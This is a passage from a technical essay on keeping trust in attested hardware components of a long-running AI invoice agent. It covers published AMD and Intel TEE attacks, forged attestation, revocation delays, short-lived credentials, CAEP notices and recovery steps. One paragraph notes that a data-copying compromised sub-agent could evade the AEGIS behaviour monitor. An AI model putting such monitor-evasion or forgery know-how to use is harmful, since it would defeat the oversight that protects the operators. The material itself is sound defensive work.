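If the verifier downloaded the list every day and the other parts closed connections when credentials expired, the delay would shrink to 23 days and one hour. Cutting the credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would save only another 55 minutes. Most of the remaining delay comes from discovery and the vendor's response, which the company can't speed up by checking its own machines more often.

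A firmware flaw can take much longer than a stolen key, because Intel's default version data reflects a fix only 12 months after disclosure.

### Mior and two earlier attacks

A vendor may know about a flaw for months before its customers do. The three published attacks on AMD's Reverse Map Table show how long this can last:

| Attack | AMD knew by | Fixes | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | 3 February 2025 | some still to come in November 2025 | October 2025 |
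| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Mior | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026; the rest planned for December | November 2026 |

For Mior, the date in the second column is an inference from The Hacker News, which reports that AMD lists SEV firmware of that date as a fix. The article appeared 93 days later, on 13 November. If the invoice agent had started a month-long task on 15 October, with its tool server on a Zen 5 machine, it would have run for 29 days before the company could read about the flaw, and the complete fix was not yet available.

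Customers were in a better position when Fabricked became public. Tom's Hardware dates the researchers' report to August 2025 and the end of the embargo to April 2026. Server makers had received the firmware about four months before the embargo ended, so a diligent cloud provider could already have installed it. AMD also published the minimum security version of the SEV firmware that a verifier should require: 29 on Milan, 28 on Genoa and 5 on the Zen 5 processors. A customer could have changed the policy on the day of disclosure and kept working.

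Not every provider has a fix ready when an attack becomes public. *RMPocalypse* states that its researchers notified AMD in February 2025, but Microsoft was still working on a fix for Azure's AMD clusters when the attack became public eight months later (The Hacker News, 2025).

Published minimum versions can change too. On 24 September 2026, AMD removed the minimum versions and mitigation bits from a bulletin it had issued that May. A company that had copied those values into its verifier would have had to find out about the revision on its own.

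Keeping a flaw secret gives providers time to install fixes before attackers learn the method. It also leaves relying parties exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently, and checking more often cannot protect them during that time.

### Repeated attestation and its limit

If the key service requests a new report from every component every ten minutes, it will detect when a component restarts with different software, moves to a machine with a different identifier, or is in debug mode when the hardware produces the report.

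Attestation can also confirm some repairs. A provider can load a new TDX module underneath a running virtual machine. According to Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026), the evidence can then show both the version at launch and the current one. The update fixes a flaw without interrupting the agent, but it does not remove an attacker who has already exploited it. If the launch version had a serious flaw, the company should restart the virtual machine and give it new keys.

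Repeated attestation does not expose a stolen key, because a nonce proves only that someone with the key signed the report recently, and the thief can do that too. In WireTap, forged reports sent to Secret Network's test network answered its challenges correctly, and a forger can answer every later challenge the same way.

A short calculation shows how little the company learns from each success. Let p be its estimate, before a check, that an attacker has the sub-agent's key. A genuine sub-agent passes the check and so does a forger, so the estimate after a passed check is

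p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

If the probability p that a component is compromised was 2% on 1 March, it is still 2% after 30 days of checks every ten minutes, or 4,320 checks. The checks become useful when somebody withdraws trust in the key, the chip or the firmware version. The next check against the new data fails, so frequent checks limit how long the component can stay in use after the withdrawal.

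*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern machine identities, recommends attestation because an agent can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. This is a good reason to check more than the credential. But the paper also says that nobody can extract the hardware's signing key, and WireTap and TEE.fail have shown that this is false.

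### Fetching fresh collateral

A new report is of little use if the verifier checks it against an old revocation list. Developers of the blockchain network NEAR had this problem because their smart contract could not update its revocation lists and instead accepted each attestation for a fixed time. In *use expiration durations from the attestation certificate*, DSharifi proposed using the expiry dates in Intel's files. Intel's revocation lists and version data both expire about 30 days after issue.

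This would replace an arbitrary time limit with Intel's own, but a verifier that waited for each list to expire could still accept a revoked key for weeks. A verifier that can download new lists should do so daily.

Expiry dates offer no protection for Nvidia's GPUs. In a sample result in Intel's documentation, the GPU's certificate is valid until December 31, 9999. The online status check is the only way for a verifier to learn that Nvidia no longer trusts that GPU.

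The key service also has to check the verifier's result. The same sample is a signed token from Intel's Trust Authority for a machine with the status OutOfDate and six applicable security advisories. By default, Intel issues a token even if the machine fails the customer's policy, though customers can change this setting for Intel machines. A key service that checked only the token's signature and expiry time would renew the credentials of a machine that had failed the policy.

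### Short-lived credentials and open sessions

A broken component with a month-long credential does not have to return to the key service during the task, so the service cannot refuse it. With an hourly credential, the component needs a new report and check every hour. If the verifier receives notice of a revocation, the component loses access at its next renewal, and nobody has to contact the other components.

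Documented lifetimes range from minutes to years:

| Item | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority token | 5 minutes in Intel's sample |
| AWS identity token | 5 minutes by default; customers can choose 1 to 60 |
| Google Confidential Space default token | a new one every hour |
| Intel's version data and revocation lists | about 30 days |
| AMD's VCEK certificates | 7 years |

Confidential Space is Google's service for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Google's *Attestation token claims* describes a launcher program inside the virtual machine that fetches the attestation token every hour.

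Access can continue after a short-lived token expires. AWS's *durationSeconds* advises the holder to use the identity token as proof of identity and exchange it for credentials at an outside service. If the invoice agent's tool server exchanged a five-minute token for a 12-hour database login, a compromised server could keep reading records until the login expired. The company therefore has to set the lifetime of the final credential as well.

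Very short credential lifetimes make the agent depend more on the verifier. If each part renews its credential halfway through its lifetime, the agent can work through a verifier outage of up to 30 minutes with one-hour credentials, but only two and a half minutes with five-minute credentials. An hour is reasonable for the planner, whose work can wait, and a shorter lifetime is better for the payment credentials, which can cause more damage.

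Endpoints usually check credentials only when an encrypted connection opens, so the tool server could keep accepting requests over an open connection from a planner whose credential expired yesterday. To prevent this, the server has to close the connection when the planner's credential expires or require the planner to authenticate again.

### Pushed notices with Shared Signals and CAEP

The key service could tell the other parts as soon as it stops trusting a component, instead of waiting for a renewal. Ordinary login systems have the same need. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, gives an example in which a user receives a token valid for an hour and loses their job after forty minutes. The common login standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, provide no way to tell the services that accept the token about the change.

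In the Shared Signals Framework, a transmitter signs a short message about a security event and a receiver acts on it. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* lists the framework among three specifications that received final approval on 2 September 2025. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the transmitter can push messages or the receiver can poll for them, and a message can concern a person, device, organisation or session.

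The events themselves come from a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types and intend them for "human or robotic users", devices, sessions and applications. None is specific to attestation, but four would suit the invoice agent:

| CAEP event | Possible use in the invoice agent |
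|---|---|
| Session revoked | the planner closes its connection to the sub-agent |
| Credential change | the tool server rejects a credential before it expires |
| Device compliance change | the key service stops accepting a server that has left its data centre |
| Risk level change | the planner holds large payments while a processor model is under suspicion |

The standard's example of a non-compliant device is one that is no longer in a trusted location, which is close to what a withdrawn ownership endorsement means.

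For a revoked certificate, the credential event has optional fields for the issuer and serial number. These fields cannot identify an individual AMD chip, because every VCEK certificate has serial number zero. The transmitter would instead have to put the chip's hardware identifier in the part of the message that names the device, and the receiver would have to know how to read it.

Companies can't assume that two products support the same events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but a product does not have to support all three. The documented channels for news from Intel, AMD and Nvidia are bulletins, lists and status checks, so the company or its verification service would have to convert that news into CAEP messages.

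In the March example, an immediate notice on 26 March would remove the last three periods and cut the delay from about 30 days to 22. But the host controls a confidential virtual machine's network connection and can discard incoming messages. The planner could not tell a blocked notice from no news. The company should therefore send notices to every part that deals with the suspect component, and keep short-lived credentials as a fallback in case a notice never arrives.

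### Lists kept by owners and registries

The provider in the example knew about the interposer on 14 March, 12 days before Intel revoked the certificate. If the provider had withdrawn its endorsement of the server that day and the key service had received a notice, the misplaced trust would have ended after 10 days. An owner's list doesn't help if the owner is dishonest or hasn't noticed the problem.

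Base, a blockchain network, uses a registry for enclaves on AWS Nitro. A registrar certifies each enclave's signing key, and verification fails once a key is no longer registered. Servers can check the registry at every request, so a key's removal can take effect before a credential expires.

A registry also has to ensure that removed entries stay removed. A bug report on Immunefi, a platform that pays rewards for finding security flaws, describes how a default list of trusted certificates could undo a revocation.

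### Checks in attestation services and agent frameworks

Developers can already build repeated attestation from existing services. Secret Network documents virtual machines that return an Intel attestation token on request. On Oasis, another blockchain network, a group of validators checks the hardware's firmware status, the measurements and the freshness of the evidence, then records its decision on the blockchain. Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* says this saves users from having to follow Intel's advisories. Users must instead trust the validators to follow the advisories, and the validators can't recognise a stolen key any better than a single verifier can if the theft hasn't been discovered.

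Agent frameworks are at an earlier stage. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, so far only a simulation, places its checks just before the model runs. If every model call in a month-long task went through these checks, they would catch a tool replaced on day 12, which a startup check would miss.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour with AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS derives rules from the job an agent is permitted to do, then attests whether the agent's observed actions satisfy them. It also looks for patterns across agents in the same cluster. Unlike the other methods, this could shorten the time it takes to discover a compromise. If a false sub-agent began approving unusual bank accounts, AEGIS might detect it from its behaviour while its attestation reports still passed. An attacker who only copied data and otherwise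 did the sub-agent's job correctly would be hard for AEGIS to detect.

Forough and colleagues conclude that no widely established framework yet combines the available hardware mechanisms into complete protection for agents in production. Developers who want an agent to react to a revocation have to build their own connections between the verifier, the credentials and the revocation notices.

### What to do after bad news

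Suppose the key service learns on 3 April that an attacker may have had the sub-agent's PCK since 4 March. It should respond in this order:

1. *Stop sending secrets.* The key service refuses to renew the sub-agent's credentials and rejects the old server's identifier. The planner stops sending it bank details.
2. *Close sessions.* The other parts end their connections to the sub-agent, including those whose credentials have not expired.
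3. *Replace keys.* The company starts a sub-agent on another server and replaces every secret that the old one held or could have requested.
4. *Mark and recompute results.* The company finds the answers that may be false and repeats the checks on the new server.
5. *Tell the agents that relied on it.* Other agents that used the answers receive a list of the affected results and dates.

As with Secret Network's new seed, the order matters: the company should exclude the old server before it replaces the keys.

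The fourth step requires a start date. The discovery on 14 March does not show when the theft happened, though the provider's access records might. CAEP messages can include the time of an event, but for a revoked session this is the time of the revocation. If the company used that time as the start date, it would miss everything the attacker did earlier. Without better evidence, the company should go back to the last reliable inspection of the server, or to the server's first use.

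If the agent handles 100 invoices a day, the sub-agent gave 2,800 answers between 4 and 31 March. If 112 of them concerned a new or changed bank account, the company should repeat those first. In the other 2,688 cases, it can compare the account with one it had successfully paid before the theft. It can cancel payments that have not gone out, but it has to ask the bank to recover those already sent. It cannot make bank details secret again once the attacker has read them.

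False answers may also have influenced other results. The company can trace the affected results by marking every answer from the suspect sub-agent, then every decision that used something already marked, until it finds no more. This works only if the agent recorded the inputs to each decision, including which machine each input came from and when. Forough and colleagues call this provenance and list it among nine security goals for agents. The company should keep these records outside the suspect machine, because someone with that machine's keys could sign false ones.

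Many agents store notes on past work and retrieve them for later tasks, which makes the tracing harder. If the planner noted in March that a supplier had moved to a new bank, it might use the false account again in June, long after the company replaced the sub-agent. The company has to either delete marked entries or restore the memory from a copy made before 4 March and repeat the later work.

Existing standards offer little support for the fifth step. The company can use CAEP to tell another organisation that a session ended or a credential changed, but CAEP has no event type for withdrawing a result. Until there is a common format, the company has to agree with its partners on how to identify affected results, and each partner has to trace them through its own agents.

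### False alarms and suspect processor generations

An agent that stopped at every security advisory would rarely finish a month-long task. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counts more than 50 advisories from Intel and AMD in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, but many were bugs in AMD's graphics products that would not affect the invoice agent. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

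A middle course is often cheaper than stopping or carrying on as usual. Suppose that, while the company investigates an alarm, it can choose between three responses:

| Response | Cost of the response | Loss if an attacker is present |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as usual | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Hold payments to new accounts | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Stop the agent | $20,000 | $0 |

If the chance of an attacker is 2%, the expected cost is $20,000 for either continuing or stopping and $3,000 for holding payments. With these illustrative figures, holding payments is the cheapest response whenever the chance of an attacker is between about 0.2% and 36%. Holding payments does not protect confidential data, so if the alarm concerns a leak, the company should withhold the sensitive records instead.

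The agent can take reversible steps automatically, such as pausing payments or refusing new credentials. A person should approve steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a key that protects stored data, because acting on a mistaken notice could destroy more than an attacker would. The receiver must also check who signed each notice, because anyone who could send false notices could shut the agent down.

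Alarms about a whole processor generation are harder to deal with, because the replacement machines may have the same flaw. Mior, for example, may affect Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well as Zen 5. If the company refused all three, it would have few SEV-SNP machines left for its tool server. It could move to TDX if it trusted the new provider to keep out the interposers needed for a DDRop attack.

Moving the tool server to TDX changes its measurement, and the key service must approve the new measurement before releasing any secrets. Other customers may also be trying to get the same machines. A company that cannot tolerate a long interruption should test a replacement on different hardware in advance, and should withhold its secrets from that replacement until it is needed.

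Some vulnerabilities will not be patched. AMD, for example, plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, so a verifier will not be able to use a newer firmware version as evidence that a machine is safe from it. If the agent paused until an update arrived, it would stay paused indefinitely. The company has to decide whether it trusts the people with physical access to the server, and reconsider when the server moves or changes hands.
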